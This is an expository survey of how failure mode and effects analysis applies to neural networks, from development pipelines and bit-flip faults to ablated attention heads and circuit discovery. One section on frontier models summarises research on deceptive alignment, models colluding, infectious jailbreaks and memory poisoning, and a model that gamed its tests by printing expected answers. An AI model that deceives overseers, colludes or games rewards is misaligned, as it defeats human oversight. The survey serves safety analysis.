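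The causes include too few layers, unsuitable pooling and a large learning rate, which are all choices that developers make before or during training. The mitigations revise those choices, usually by retraining the network, and do not repair a block in the trained network.

Dying ReLU is the failure mode in the table that most resembles a broken component. ReLU is a function that leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. If training adjusts the weights in steps that are too large, a neuron can end up receiving a negative sum on every input. It then always outputs zero and normally stops learning. An engineer can detect this by inspecting activations. But the network does not rely on a dead neuron, and other neurons may have learned its job, so counting dead neurons is not enough to show an effect on the vehicle.

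Qi and colleagues assume that mitigation is easier at the higher levels, and they allow a team to stop before analyzing the inside of the model if it has already found and mitigated all the hazards.

### The development process as a list of rows

If most of the causes lie in the developers' decisions, an FMEA can list those decisions in its item column. *Introducing The ML FMEA* (2025), by Schmitt, Seifert and colleagues from the self-driving company Torc Robotics and the inspection firm TÜV Rheinland, takes this approach. It adapts the process FMEA used in factories to the pipeline, the series of steps by which a company builds and maintains a model, and does not analyse the model itself. ISO/IEC TR 5469, the report whose block diagram Ladkin criticised, had already suggested an FMEA at the process level but gave little guidance on how to do one.

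Their pipeline has eleven steps, each phrased as a function. For each step they list three to six potential failures, 37 in all, and match them with practices developers already know. The table gives one failure per step.

| Step | A potential failure | A suggested control |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Collect data requests | A late request leaves the model with data from the wrong season | Specify season, place and time of day |
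| 2. Collect data | The data set is incomplete | Sample widely, including rare events |
| 3. Ingest data | A security breach exposes sensitive data | Encrypt transfers and control access |
| 4. Validate data | Undetected anomalies introduce bias | Check automatically for outliers, gaps and duplicates |
| 5. Preprocess data | Wrong scaling distorts relationships in the data | Automate the construction of input variables |
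| 6. Train model | The model fits its training examples too closely and does poorly on others | Test it on different held-out portions of the data |
| 7. Tune model | Training settings are poor | Search the settings systematically |
| 8. Analyse model | The team relies on a single measure of performance | Use several measures |
| 9. Deploy model | The model keeps learning in service and learns something wrong | Switch off learning in service |
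| 10. Validate model | The test data is not independent and gives false confidence | Collect an independent data set |
| 11. Analyse model feedback | Performance drifts without anyone noticing | Monitor for drift |

The template adds guide words, as a HAZOP does. For the preprocessing step, Schmitt and colleagues work through three rows:

- "Missing" leads to the failure mode "insufficient data preprocessing". The cause is poor handling of missing values, which can introduce bias, and the control is a standard procedure for cleaning data.
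- "Incorrect" leads to the same failure mode. This time the cause is wrong scaling, and the control is automated feature engineering, the construction of useful input variables from raw data.
- "Too little" leads to it again. The cause is inadequate feature engineering, and the control is a record of every transformation.

The relay's worksheet would list these as three causes of one failure mode. The third control is also a loose fit, because a record of the transformations helps someone find a mistake later but does not improve the input variables. A development team rates severity, occurrence and detection itself and multiplies the ratings into a risk priority number, a score that the car industry had dropped from its own handbook six years earlier.

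Process steps satisfy most of the five requirements better than anything inside the model. The people who run a pipeline can agree on where one step ends, even though companies divide their pipelines differently. They can also write down each step's purpose before judging its result. When the company trains a new version of the model, the steps remain, whereas a particular neuron may do something else.

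The requirement of a traceable effect is much harder to meet. Suppose the cleaning procedure deletes every camera record with a gap in it, and most of the gaps occur on rainy nights. The training data then includes fewer rainy nights, and the model may fail to detect pedestrians in the rain. The analyst can guess the direction of the effect, but the team would have to train the model with and without the deleted records to measure it, because training combines the influence of all the data in one set of weights. A carmaker can look up the effect of a bad weld in the design FMEA of the hinge, but nobody has an equivalent document for the network, so the severity ratings in the process FMEA rest largely on judgement.

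In 2025 Schmitt and colleagues still called for a proof of concept. The follow-up, *The ML FMEA in Action* (Schmitt, Shinde and colleagues, 2026), describes applications to autonomous vehicles and humanoid robots. It adds a "Step Zero" for defining the problem and analysing hazards in the whole system before anyone requests data, and a step for constructing the ground truth (the answers that a model learns to reproduce) or the reward signal. It also introduces new criteria for severity, occurrence and detection, because the traditional ones proved ambiguous when applied to development work. This may be because a factory can count bad welds per thousand, whereas a company may prepare a given data set only once.

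Without a reward step, a process FMEA would have a serious gap. In the example of the model that learned to print expected answers, every other step could go as planned because the mistake was in the reward. A row for the reward prompts someone to ask how a model could earn it without doing the work, though that person may not think of the answer.

### Proposals for the most capable models

Safety researchers have also considered FMEA for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) describes the method as a fairly reductive, divide-and-conquer approach that considers each component's failure modes in turn. *From nuclear safety to LLM security* (2025) lists it among strategies for systems built on language models and also defines it by the failure of components. The proposals differ considerably in what counts as a component.

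Koessler and Schuett (2023), in *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, reviewed techniques from other industries for companies that aim to build AI with broadly human-level abilities. FMEA is not among the ten techniques they selected. Their criteria excluded methods originally developed to assess hardware reliability, though they thought such methods might become more relevant later. They noted that other researchers had adapted FMEA to AI, and they encouraged companies to try system-theoretic process analysis, which examines how the controls on a system can fail to have the desired effect. Their doubts about two other classical methods, fault trees and event trees, also apply to FMEA, because catastrophes may arise from interactions among technical, economic and political factors as well as from the failure of individual components.

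*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) is a more direct adaptation, with a framework modelled on FMEA and similar methods. The developer first specifies the unacceptable outcomes and justifies assumptions about the setting. The developer then divides the "macrosystem", which is all the models, other software and people involved in a deployment, into subsystems, such as an AI agent together with a classifier that monitors its outputs. The next step is to argue that no subsystem is likely to cause an unacceptable outcome on its own, and the last is to consider what several could do together.

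The last two stages resemble the single-failure rule followed by a search for dangerous combinations. Combinations matter more here than in the compressor, because a thousand copies of one model have identical weights and may respond to the same input in the same way, while two relays from different suppliers rarely weld shut at the same time. Clymer and colleagues describe "infectious jailbreaks", inputs that make a model misbehave and pass the same input on to other models. They also consider models that pretend to share their developers' aims and then act together. Assuming that everything else works normally would hide most of the danger in either scenario.

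The unit Clymer and colleagues use has a clear boundary because engineers configured the agent and its monitor. The list of failures is less certain to be complete. They acknowledge that a red team, a group that searches for ways to cause harm, is unlikely to think of every strategy open to a model or its users. The developer must then argue that the team is good enough compared with whoever might misuse the system, which is a weaker claim than having checked every part on a drawing.

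Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, give a sample FMEA row in which the component is the system's "alignment mechanism", such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, where people judge a model's outputs and training strengthens the kind they prefer. The failure mode is deceptive alignment, in which a model appears to share its developers' aims while pursuing others. The cause is that training rewards outputs that trick the people judging them, and the effect is harmful action that nobody requested. The paper rates the severity as catastrophic, the occurrence as low but above zero, and the chance of detection as extremely low.

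Reinforcement learning from human feedback is a step in making a model, though this row seems to treat it as a part of one. The step can no longer fail once training has finished, and the deception would be a property of the whole model. The row makes more sense in a process FMEA, where the step's function might be to give the model the intended aims and its failure would be to leave the model with different ones.

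Touzet and colleagues say the ratings produce an extreme criticality score. On the traditional scale, multiplying ratings of 10 for severity, 2 for occurrence and 10 for detection would give 200, slightly more than the compressor relay's 189. A team that ranked its rows by this product could give a deceptive AI system and a sticking relay similar priority.

The most recent proposal, the "AI-FMEA" that Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) present in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, omits the item column. Instead, it assigns each failure mode to one or more of four levels: technical components, the agent's operating loop, its conduct, and the network of agents and people around it. The twelve failure modes include hallucination, unsound reasoning, unsafe actions and memory poisoning, in which false information enters an agent's stored memory. Other columns give typical causes, signs an operator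 might use to detect the problem, and controls.

Even the lowest level treats the model as a single unit, alongside the data pipeline, the retrieval system and the serving infrastructure. The levels also overlap, since unsafe actions belong to levels 2 and 3, and traps set by an adversary to levels 2 through 4. The table therefore can't be used to trace a failure to a single component, whereas the formal model of Luttermann and colleagues can. An engineer who observes an unsafe action can look up plausible causes and controls in the table, but can't use it to argue that every part has been examined.

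Pan and colleagues look beyond individual parts because a system can cause an incorrect action even when no component appears to have failed in isolation. In one of their examples, a maintenance assistant retrieves an outdated procedure, its language model presents the procedure as current, and a technician follows it. An FMEA could still include this case if designers had given one component the function of checking the procedure's date. They can assign that function to a retrieval system, but they have no comparable way to assign it to an attention head.

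These reports show that practitioners can draw up worksheets for workflow steps, development steps, whole models and subsystems that contain models. They are poor evidence that a network has no usable parts, because only Qi and colleagues drew up a worksheet for the inside of a network. That group took its nodes from the architecture without testing whether each block did a separate job.

| Analysis | Method | Unit |
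|---|---|---|
| Salay, Angus and Czarnecki, as described in *Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* | FMEA for classification | Perception model |
| Smith and colleagues | Hazard contribution modes, for use alongside FMEA | Output of a learned component |
| Qi and colleagues | Three-level HAZOP | System parts, development steps, and layers or blocks of layers |
| Mercolli and colleagues | Clinical process FMEA with a fault tree | Workflow step, with the model as one step |
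| Campean and colleagues | Functional FMEA | Function of the whole sign-recognition system |
| Schmitt and colleagues | Process FMEA | Step in the development pipeline |
| Clymer and colleagues | Safety case modelled partly on FMEA | Subsystem, such as an agent with its monitor |
| Touzet and colleagues | Sample FMEA row with criticality ratings | "Alignment mechanism", in practice a training step |
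| Pan and colleagues | AI-FMEA | No item; failure modes sorted by level |

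## What happens when layers, neurons and attention heads are broken

Qi and colleagues listed a network's layers as rows in an FMEA but did not test what each layer contributed. A researcher can test this by breaking one part and measuring the effect on the output, whereas an FMEA row only records a predicted effect. Reliability engineers run such experiments to find out how well a network works when the chips running it have faults. Interpretability researchers, who study how trained networks arrive at their outputs, ablate (disable) parts to find out what those parts do.

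### Faults in the hardware

A computer often stores each number in a network as 32 bits, and radiation, heat or a drop in voltage can flip one of them. Most flips change the number too little to matter. The most dangerous flip is in the leading bit of the exponent, which sets the number's order of magnitude. Geissler, Qutub and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a Safety Case for Hardware Fault Tolerance in Convolutional Neural Networks*, explain that trained weights lie close to zero, where this bit is 0. Flipping it to 1 multiplies the weight by 2¹²⁸, so a weight of 0.02 becomes roughly 7 × 10³⁶. In ResNet-50, a common image classifier, this bit accounted for 99.8 per cent of the misclassifications caused by bit flips in the weights.

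The effect of a bit flip also depends on where it happens. Beyer, Morozov and colleagues (2020), in *Fault Injectors for TensorFlow*, flipped one random bit in one random number of a chosen layer's output, 100 times for each layer. In a 12-layer network that reads traffic signs, the last layer was the most critical, because an error there reaches the output directly. In VGG16 and VGG19, two larger image classifiers, the first max-pooling layers were the most critical. These layers shrink the image by keeping only the largest value in each small patch. An engineer therefore cannot tell how critical a layer is from its position alone. In another network, errors in additions did more harm than errors in multiplications, even though it had fewer additions.

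Mahmoud, Hari and colleagues (2020), in *HarDNN*, looked for a smaller unit than the layer. They decided against single neurons because each neuron in an image classifier responds to one place in the image, so its importance changes when the object moves. They chose the feature map, the grid of values that one filter produces as it scans the whole image, and defined its vulnerability as

vulnerability = P(an error originates in the map) × P(the error corrupts the output)

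They take the first probability to be proportional to the map's share of the network's arithmetic, and estimate the second by injecting errors. These probabilities correspond roughly to the failure rate λ_p and the factor β in the Department of Defense's criticality number. On average, 30 per cent of the maps accounted for 76 per cent of the corrupted outputs. An engineer can therefore get much of the benefit of full duplication by computing only those maps twice and comparing the results.

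Range restriction is a remedy that takes less computation. Chen, Li and Pattabiraman (2020), in *A Low-cost Fault Corrector for Deep Neural Networks through Range Restriction*, recorded the largest values that selected layers produced on training data, then capped any later value that exceeded them. In one of their driving networks, a fault changed the steering angle from 156.58° to −46.47°. With the caps, the angle was 156.91°. A cap shrinks the error enough for the network to tolerate it, though it does not recover the original value. The share of faults that corrupted the output without warning fell from 14.92 to 0.44 per cent in classifiers, and from 23.76 to 2.49 per cent in driving networks.

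Geissler and colleagues used similar caps in an outline safety case and tried them on a classifier for traffic cameras. They estimated risk by multiplying the probability of an uncaught error by its severity, then adding these up over all types of fault. They counted mistaking a pedestrian for background as severe, but not mistaking a car for a truck. This method resembles the risk priority number, with measured probabilities in place of some of the ratings.

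Most of this work concentrates on one fault at a time, and combinations would quickly become unmanageable. El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault (2017), in *On The Robustness of a Neural Network*, consider chips in which each neuron is a separate physical circuit that can fail on its own. A chip with 150 neurons can lose 50 of them in about 2 × 10⁴⁰ different ways. Since nobody can test them all, they use a limit on the error that an engineer can calculate from the weights. For a single dead neuron it comes to

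error ≤ C × w_out × (K × N × w) × (K × N × w) × …

with one bracket for each later layer. C is the largest value that the neuron can output, w_out is the largest weight leading to the final output, and K is the steepest slope of the function that neurons apply to their inputs. N is the number of neurons in the later layer, and w is the largest weight leading into it. If C is 1, w_out is 0.1 and each of two later layers has a bracket equal to 0.5, the error cannot exceed 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.025. El Mhamdi and colleagues also point out that a network tolerates dead neurons only if it has more neurons than it needs.

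This work is sound as an FMEA of the arithmetic. A layer or feature map has a clear boundary, and its function is to compute the correct output from its weights and inputs. Its failure modes are particular bit flips, which an engineer can list. Injecting each flip shows its effect, and the single-failure rule is realistic because flips are so rare that two are unlikely to occur in the same run.

The same definition of function limits what the analysis can find. Engineers compare the faulty network's output with its "golden run", the output of the same network without the fault. Geissler and colleagues count a corruption only when the intact network classified the image correctly, so they leave out images that the network always gets wrong. In the earlier example, the model passes its tests by writing a program that prints the expected answers, and that program is the golden run. A bit flip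 that led the model to write a program that solves the problem would count as a corruption, and range restriction would help prevent it.

### A circuit that picks the right name

Researchers can learn more about behaviour from ablation experiments, because they choose a task with a right answer. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small, a language model OpenAI released in 2019, predicts the next word after "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object, and the likely mistake is "John".

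The model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, and converts the scores into probabilities. Wang and colleagues subtracted the wrong name's logit from the right name's. The difference averaged 3.56 over 100,000 sentences. A difference of that size makes the right name about 35 times (e^3.56) as probable as the wrong one.

GPT-2 small has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each. Wang and colleagues traced the task to a circuit, a subset of the network's parts and connections that carries out one behaviour. The circuit contains 26 of the 144 heads, grouped into seven classes.

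| Class | Heads | Role in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token heads | 2 | Record, at the word after the first "John", which word came before it |
| Duplicate token heads | 3 | Mark the second "John" as a repeat |
| Induction heads | 4 | Mark the same repeat, using the record left by the previous token heads |
| S-inhibition heads | 4 | Steer the name movers' attention away from "John" |
| Name mover heads | 3 | Attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
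| Negative name mover heads | 2 | Lower the logit of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover heads | 8 | Take over from the name movers after an ablation |

The researchers ablated a head by replacing its output with its average output on sentences of the same form that contained three unrelated names. This preserves the grammar the sentences share but removes the information about which name occurs twice.

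The researchers had good evidence for what the name movers do. On average, these heads gave the right name 59 per cent of their attention. The researchers also tested each head largely in isolation, by calculating from the weights what it would write if it attended fully to a given name. That name was among the head's top five predictions more than 95 per cent of the time, compared with less than 20 per cent for an average head.

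### A worksheet row for a name mover

An analyst could use this circuit to fill in a worksheet like the compressor relay's for head 9.9, a name mover in the tenth layer (the numbering starts at zero).

| Column | Entry based on the circuit | Complication |
|---|---|---|
| Item | Attention head 9.9 | None, since the architecture fixes its boundary |
| Function | Copy the name that occurs only once to the end of the sentence | Researchers inferred this from the head's behaviour on one task |
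| Failure mode | Copies no name | Different ablations imitate this in different ways |
| Cause | Hardware fault | Most wrong answers in ordinary use need no such fault |
| Operating phase | Sentence with two names, one of them repeated | The head also runs on all other text |
| Local effect | "Mary" loses this head's contribution | None |
| Next higher effect | The name movers as a group contribute less | Later heads change their contributions |
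| System effect | The model may answer "John" | The model still strongly favours "Mary", even without all three name movers |
| Detection | Compare the head's output with its normal output | Somebody must know the normal output for that sentence |
| Compensating provision | None in the design | Other heads make up most of the loss |
| Severity | Critical for this task | Slight |

The most serious error is in the system effect. When Wang and colleagues ablated all three name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5 per cent, from 3.56 to about 3.38. At 3.38 the right name is still 29 times as probable as the wrong one. The negative name movers now subtracted less from the logit difference, and one of them added to it. Several heads that had hardly mattered before became the main contributors. The researchers selected eight of these, using a cut-off they describe as arbitrary, and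 called them backup name movers.

The analyst could correct the row by listing the eight backups as a compensating provision. That would help with this ablation, but an analyst who relied on the circuit diagram would badly misjudge the effects of some others. Wang and colleagues removed the same sets of heads from the circuit and from the whole model, and searched for sets that made the two perform differently. The largest gap they found in logit difference was 3.09, which is 87 per cent of the intact model's score.

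The circuit predicts the effect of a wrong signal much better than the effect of a missing one. When the researchers replaced the output of the four S-inhibition heads with their output on sentences in which the two names had swapped roles, the logit difference went from 3.55 to −3.16, so the model now favored "John" about as strongly as it had favored "Mary". Reversing only the information about the name's position gave −0.99, and reversing only the information about its identity gave 1.77. This failure spreads as the diagram suggests, with the name movers receiving the wrong signal, attending to the wrong name and copying it. The backup heads did not restore the correct answer, presumably because they depend on the same signal.

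Even a correct row would miss the errors that GPT-2 small makes with every head intact. The circuit finds the right name by avoiding whichever name occurs twice. Wang and colleagues added a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the final clause, so that both names occurred twice. The model then preferred the wrong name in 23.4 per cent of cases, up from 0.7 per cent. Adding an extra mention of "John" instead had no such effect. Nothing had broken, so this is a functional insufficiency. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) found that the intact model got only 79.7 per cent of the paper's prompts for this task right. Its accuracy was presumably lower than in Wang and colleagues' original test because an answer counted as right only if the correct name beat every other word, not just the other name.

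### Self-repair

Wang and colleagues guessed that the backup heads came from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network so that it learns not to rely on any one of them. In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues found similar behaviour in a language model trained without dropout, a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepMind's Chinchilla. They gave it 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about which sport Honus Wagner played, and ablated one layer at a time by replacing the layer's output with its output on other prompts.

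They compared two measures of a layer's importance. The direct effect is what the layer itself adds to the logit of the model's answer, with everything else held fixed. The total effect is the change in that logit when the layer is removed and all later layers respond. The total effect was often smaller than the direct effect, although one would expect it to be at least as large, since later layers might depend on the missing one. When a middle layer was removed, changes in later layers made up for about 70 per cent of the loss. If such a layer had contributed 2.0 to the logit, removing it would lower the logit by only about 0.6.

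McGrath and colleagues named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads when it lost one. Typically, one later attention layer contributed more, while groups of neurons that normally suppress the favoured answer suppressed it less. The compensation was quite regular on average. At layer 23 of 32, a linear fit between the direct effect and the compensation explained 92 per cent of the variation.

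The regularity did not survive a broader test. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated single heads in several families of models on ordinary text, including a million tokens of the data that had trained a model called Pythia-1B. They defined

self-repair = change in logit − change in the head's direct effect

If a head contributes 0.5 to a logit and removing it lowers that logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Many heads in later layers showed some self-repair, but the amount varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes the model's prediction improved without the head. An average entered in the worksheet would be a poor guide to any particular input.

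Rushing and Nanda also found that part of the repair came from rescaling rather than from backups. Before a model computes its logits, it rescales its final vector to a standard size. Removing a head usually makes that vector smaller, so the rescaling magnifies whatever remains. They attribute possibly 30 per cent of self-repair to this effect.

Another part of the repair comes from neurons that normally cancel some of a head's contribution. Suppose a head adds 1.0 to the logit of the right answer, and a later neuron that reads the head's output subtracts 0.7. Without the head, the neuron has nothing to cancel, so the logit falls by only 0.3. The neurons involved change with the input, so any list of compensating parts would too. For one head in a small Pythia model, no neuron ranked among the top ten for repair on more than 16 per cent of the tokens studied.

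### Counterweights and the single-failure rule

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that self-repair in general works like the cancelling neuron. They had four models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters each, judge whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two "core" neurons carried slightly more than half of the verdict. The researchers varied the signal in these neurons by degrees, on a scale they call the dose, λ. At λ = 1 the signal has its normal value, and at λ = −1 it has the value that belongs to the opposite verdict. At λ = 0 it lies halfway between. For most of the later components that they tested, the contribution to the verdict roughly followed a straight line:

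E(λ) = own + γλ

Here "own" is the component's contribution at the halfway point, and γ is the strength of its response to the core. A component with a negative γ is a counterweight, which opposes the core in the intact model and opposes it less as the core weakens. In Gemma-2-9B, one such neuron had an own value of −0.332 on true statements and a γ of −0.727. It contributed about −1.06 in the intact model, −0.33 at the halfway point and +0.40 with the signal reversed. A researcher who measured only the intact model and the halfway point would see a gain of 0.73 and might conclude that the neuron had begun acting as a backup. The intermediate doses indicate that its response to the core stayed the same throughout.

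Of the 81 components that the core could influence, 68 responded measurably. Of these, 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays, which weaken along with the core. The researchers then returned to GPT-2 small and varied the signal in two of the three name movers. Seven of the ten later heads they examined followed the straight line, and all seven were counterweights. Head 10.7, one of Wang and colleagues' negative name movers, was by far the strongest.

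These results make it likely that much of what looks like repair is already present in the intact model, but they don't establish that all of it is. Ahmad and colleagues chose components whose weights connect them with words for truth and falsehood, and studied only one answer position. Slightly curved lines also fitted the intermediate doses better than straight ones. In GPT-2 small, they left the third name mover's signal alone, and two of the backup heads, 10.1 and 10.6, showed no measurable response. Some heads might therefore take over only when all three name movers are gone.

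The distinction matters for FMEA because an analyst would list a backup, but not a counterweight, in the column for compensating provisions. A counterweight is more like the spring that pushes against the pressure in a valve. The spring extends when the pressure drops, but an engineer wouldn't list it as a backup source of pressure.

According to Ahmad and colleagues, an ablated network can still satisfy the single-failure rule because the counterweights respond to their inputs exactly as before. But their outputs change, so the analyst cannot calculate a failure's effect by subtracting the part's contribution and holding everything else fixed. In the cancelling neuron example, that method predicts a loss of 1.0, but the real loss is 0.3.

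If γ were fixed, an analyst could measure it once and calculate the effect of a failure from it. But "loses its output" does not correspond to one dose, λ. Replacing a head's output with its average produces a different λ for each sentence, so the same ablation can be a mild failure for one sentence and an extreme one for another. The straight-line relationship breaks down when λ falls outside the range from −1 to 1. Ahmad and colleagues found that this happened in 40 per cent of sentence pairs for name mover 9.6 and 8 per cent for head 9.9.

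Worksheet rows that each record a single failure are also hard to combine. In models with two core neurons, slightly weakening both affected later components by more than the sum of the separate effects. A small effect is ambiguous, because the ablated part may contribute little, or it may contribute a lot while other parts strongly counteract it. McGrath and colleagues ask whether the component responsible for an output is the one that produces it in the intact network or the one that compensates after an ablation. Ablation alone doesn't answer that question, which an analyst has to settle to fill in a worksheet with one part per row.

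### How far these parts meet the five requirements

Layers, neurons and heads meet the requirement of an agreed boundary. For example, any two analysts will count 144 heads in GPT-2 small. The boundary is less certain for a group of heads such as "the backup name movers", because its membership depends on a cut-off, and another analyst might draw an entirely different circuit.

These parts also have a stated function and a finite list of failure modes if we treat them as arithmetic, but researchers have at best inferred what they contribute to behaviour in one task. The name movers are a favourable case because the test on their weights supports the same description as their behaviour. The induction heads are harder to assign a single function. Earlier researchers knew them as heads that continue a repeated sequence by predicting what came next the first time, but in Wang and colleagues'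 circuit they mainly mark where a name first occurred. A list of failure modes for continuing sequences would not cover that job, and nobody knows how many other jobs the same heads have.

Layers, neurons and attention heads only partly meet the requirement of a traceable effect. A researcher can measure the effect of any single ablation, which is an advantage over a worksheet that rests on judgement, but often cannot predict it from the part's normal contribution. Prediction may be easier for some heads. Rushing and Nanda have the impression, which they call anecdotal, that later parts do not compensate for the loss of previous token heads and induction heads. If that holds up, a worksheet row for one of those heads could be more accurate than the row for a name mover head.

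The weakest point of treating heads as components is that their roles may not be stable across tasks and models. Rushing and Nanda saw the "backup" name movers moving names in ordinary text with nothing ablated, so the label describes their role in one task and would mislead an analyst who took it as their general function. In a preliminary look at GPT-2 medium, the next larger model in the family, Wang and colleagues again found a small set of heads that directly affected the answer, but not all of them attended to the two names. The row for head 9.9 may not apply even to the next model in the same family, whereas an engineer can often reuse a relay's failure modes from one compressor to the next.

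## Whether two analysts would find the same circuit

A circuit might make a better worksheet row than a single attention head, because one row could hold all the heads that perform the same function, such as the name movers in GPT-2 small and their backups. But an analyst has to find a circuit's boundary by experiment, and if a second competent analyst would draw it elsewhere, the circuit has no agreed boundary.

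### How analysts find and score a circuit

Wang and colleagues traced their circuit by hand, but programs now do most of this work. The analyst represents the network as a graph whose nodes are attention heads and blocks of neurons. An edge joins two nodes if the earlier one's output can feed into the later one, so even a small model has tens of thousands of edges. The analyst then chooses a task and collects prompts for it, each with a corrupted version that lacks the information needed to answer correctly.

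ACDC, a widely used program, starts at the output and works backwards. It replaces the signal on one edge with the signal from the corrupted prompt and sees how far the output moves. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, give the rule as

delete edge e if KL(full model ‖ circuit without e) < τ

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. The analyst chooses the threshold τ, and a higher τ gives a smaller circuit that reproduces the model less closely. The order of testing can also affect the result, because the program judges each edge with earlier deletions in place. Faster "attribution" methods estimate the importance of every edge at once and keep the highest-ranked edges.

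The usual score for the result is faithfulness. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, define it as

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) ÷ (m(G) − m(∅))

A circuit's faithfulness is (m(C) − m(∅)) ÷ (m(G) − m(∅)), where m is the logit difference between the right answer and a wrong one, G is the full model, C is the circuit with everything else ablated, and ∅ is the model with everything ablated. If m is 3.5 for G, 2.9 for C and 0.5 for ∅, faithfulness is 2.4 ÷ 3.0 = 0.8, a common minimum.

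A circuit with a high faithfulness score can contain more than one mechanism. Rai and colleagues found one circuit in Llama-3.1-8B for addition and another for tracking which object is in which box. Each was nearly useless for the other task: the addition circuit scored −0.17 on boxes, and the box circuit scored 0.12 on addition. When they mixed the two sets of prompts, the method returned one circuit that scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes. An analyst who saw only those last two scores could enter two mechanisms in the worksheet as one item.

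### Small networks with every explanation listed

Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the evidence, under stated assumptions, leaves only one possible value for it. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) applies the term to explanations of neural networks, calling an explanation identifiable if it is the only one that meets the accepted criteria. A weaker version may be enough for some purposes. *Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) describes identifiability "up to an equivalence class", where the evidence narrows the hypotheses to a group but cannot distinguish between its members.

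Méloux and colleagues trained networks small enough for a computer to try every circuit. One network, with two hidden layers of three neurons each, computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They ran each possible subnetwork on its own and found 85 that reproduced the behaviour perfectly. They then listed the ways to interpret each circuit's neurons as logic gates and found an average of 535.8 valid interpretations per circuit, or about 45,500 in total.

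Two analysts can find different logic gates in the same neuron if they set different thresholds for counting it as "on". Suppose a neuron's activation is 0.1 when both inputs are 0, 0.6 when one of them is 1, and 1.2 when both are. An analyst who sets the threshold at 0.3 finds an OR gate, and one who sets it at 0.9 finds an AND gate. Both interpretations may fit the neurons that come next. But the analysts would list different failure modes, because switching on when only one input is 1 is correct for an OR gate and a failure for an AND gate.

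When the hidden layers went from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, at least up to four gates. A language model, which has to fit many tasks into its weights, might therefore allow fewer explanations per task. But size alone does not seem to remove the problem. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, just the last few layers contained 3,209 valid circuits.

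### Searching for a second circuit in a language model

Listing every circuit in GPT-2 small is infeasible, but an analyst can look for a second one. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) did this for the task of choosing between Mary and John by penalising the search for reusing edges from the first circuit. They found circuits of 1,158 and 1,289 edges, each less than 4 per cent of the model's total. With all other edges set to zero, each circuit produced the right name every time. The two circuits shared 96 of their 2,351 distinct edges, which gives a Jaccard index (shared edges divided by all distinct edges) of 4.1 per cent. The penalty was not the main reason for the difference, because twenty searches without it, differing only in their random starting points, had just 20 edges in common out of 6,560.

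An analyst could not enter the second circuit as a compensating provision for the first, as they could a second pump installed in parallel. When Chen and colleagues removed the first circuit from the model, accuracy fell to 46.2 per cent, about the level of guessing, although 1,193 of the second circuit's edges were still in place. The second circuit works when the rest of the model is inactive, but apparently not when everything except the first circuit is left running.

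Chen and colleagues also found a three-edge path from the input through the first block of neurons and head 10.7 to the output. Removing any one of these edges from the full model left accuracy at 99.8 per cent or more, while removing any two reduced it to about 31 per cent. An analyst following the single-failure rule would therefore record three harmless failures on the worksheet. Testing every pair of edges is impractical because a graph of this size has more than 500 million pairs.

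Even arbitrary details of the search can change the circuit. ACDC visits the heads within a layer in numerical order, although the numbering is arbitrary. When Chen and colleagues shuffled that order and kept the threshold fixed, the resulting circuits shared only 174 of 608 edges. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) compared two attribution methods on six tasks and five models. Circuits that the two methods found for the same task overlapped by 0.23 on average, while circuits that one method found for two different tasks overlapped by 0.56, so the choice of method affected the circuit more than the choice of task did.

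Li and Subramani's circuits were made of whole heads and blocks of neurons, which may be too coarse. With one of the methods, ablating another task's circuit hurt performance on a task almost as much as ablating that task's own circuit. Circuits made of individual neurons were much more specific to their tasks, but the neurons in them varied from prompt to prompt. Typically only about 4 per cent of the neurons in one prompt's circuit also appeared in the circuits of at least half the prompts for that task.

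Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, made a complete search possible in pretrained models by limiting it to groups of 12 neurons, each of which has 4,096 subsets. One question was who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*. The right answer is Scar, and the intermediate step is Simba. Yavuz selected 12 neurons and replaced their activations with those recorded when the model was asked only who the main character is. Across all the two-step questions of this kind, this made the model prefer the intermediate answer in 10 of 11 cases for Qwen3-1.7B, 10 of 11 for Llama-3.2-1B and 8 of 10 for Gemma-3-1B, while replacing the activations of 12 random neurons never had this effect.

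Changing the answer rarely required the full group. On the *Lion King* question, 4 neurons were enough in Qwen, 7 in Gemma and 8 in Llama. For some questions, either of two subsets with no neurons in common could change the answer. This was true for 3 of the 10 questions where the full group changed the answer in Qwen, 7 of 10 in Llama and 7 of 8 in Gemma. Such alternatives were common when the model only slightly preferred the right answer (13 of 15 cases) and less common when it strongly preferred it (4 of 13), although Yavuz chose the cutoff between slight and strong after seeing some of the results. Whether a neuron group looks indispensable or replaceable may therefore depend partly on how close the model already was to changing its answer.

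The groups were stable in some respects. Subsets ranked by effect stayed in almost the same order when Yavuz rephrased a question, and the groups had little effect on other questions. This is encouraging for an analyst who needs a unit for one narrow use, but an analyst could never finish a worksheet that needed a new set of neurons for every question.

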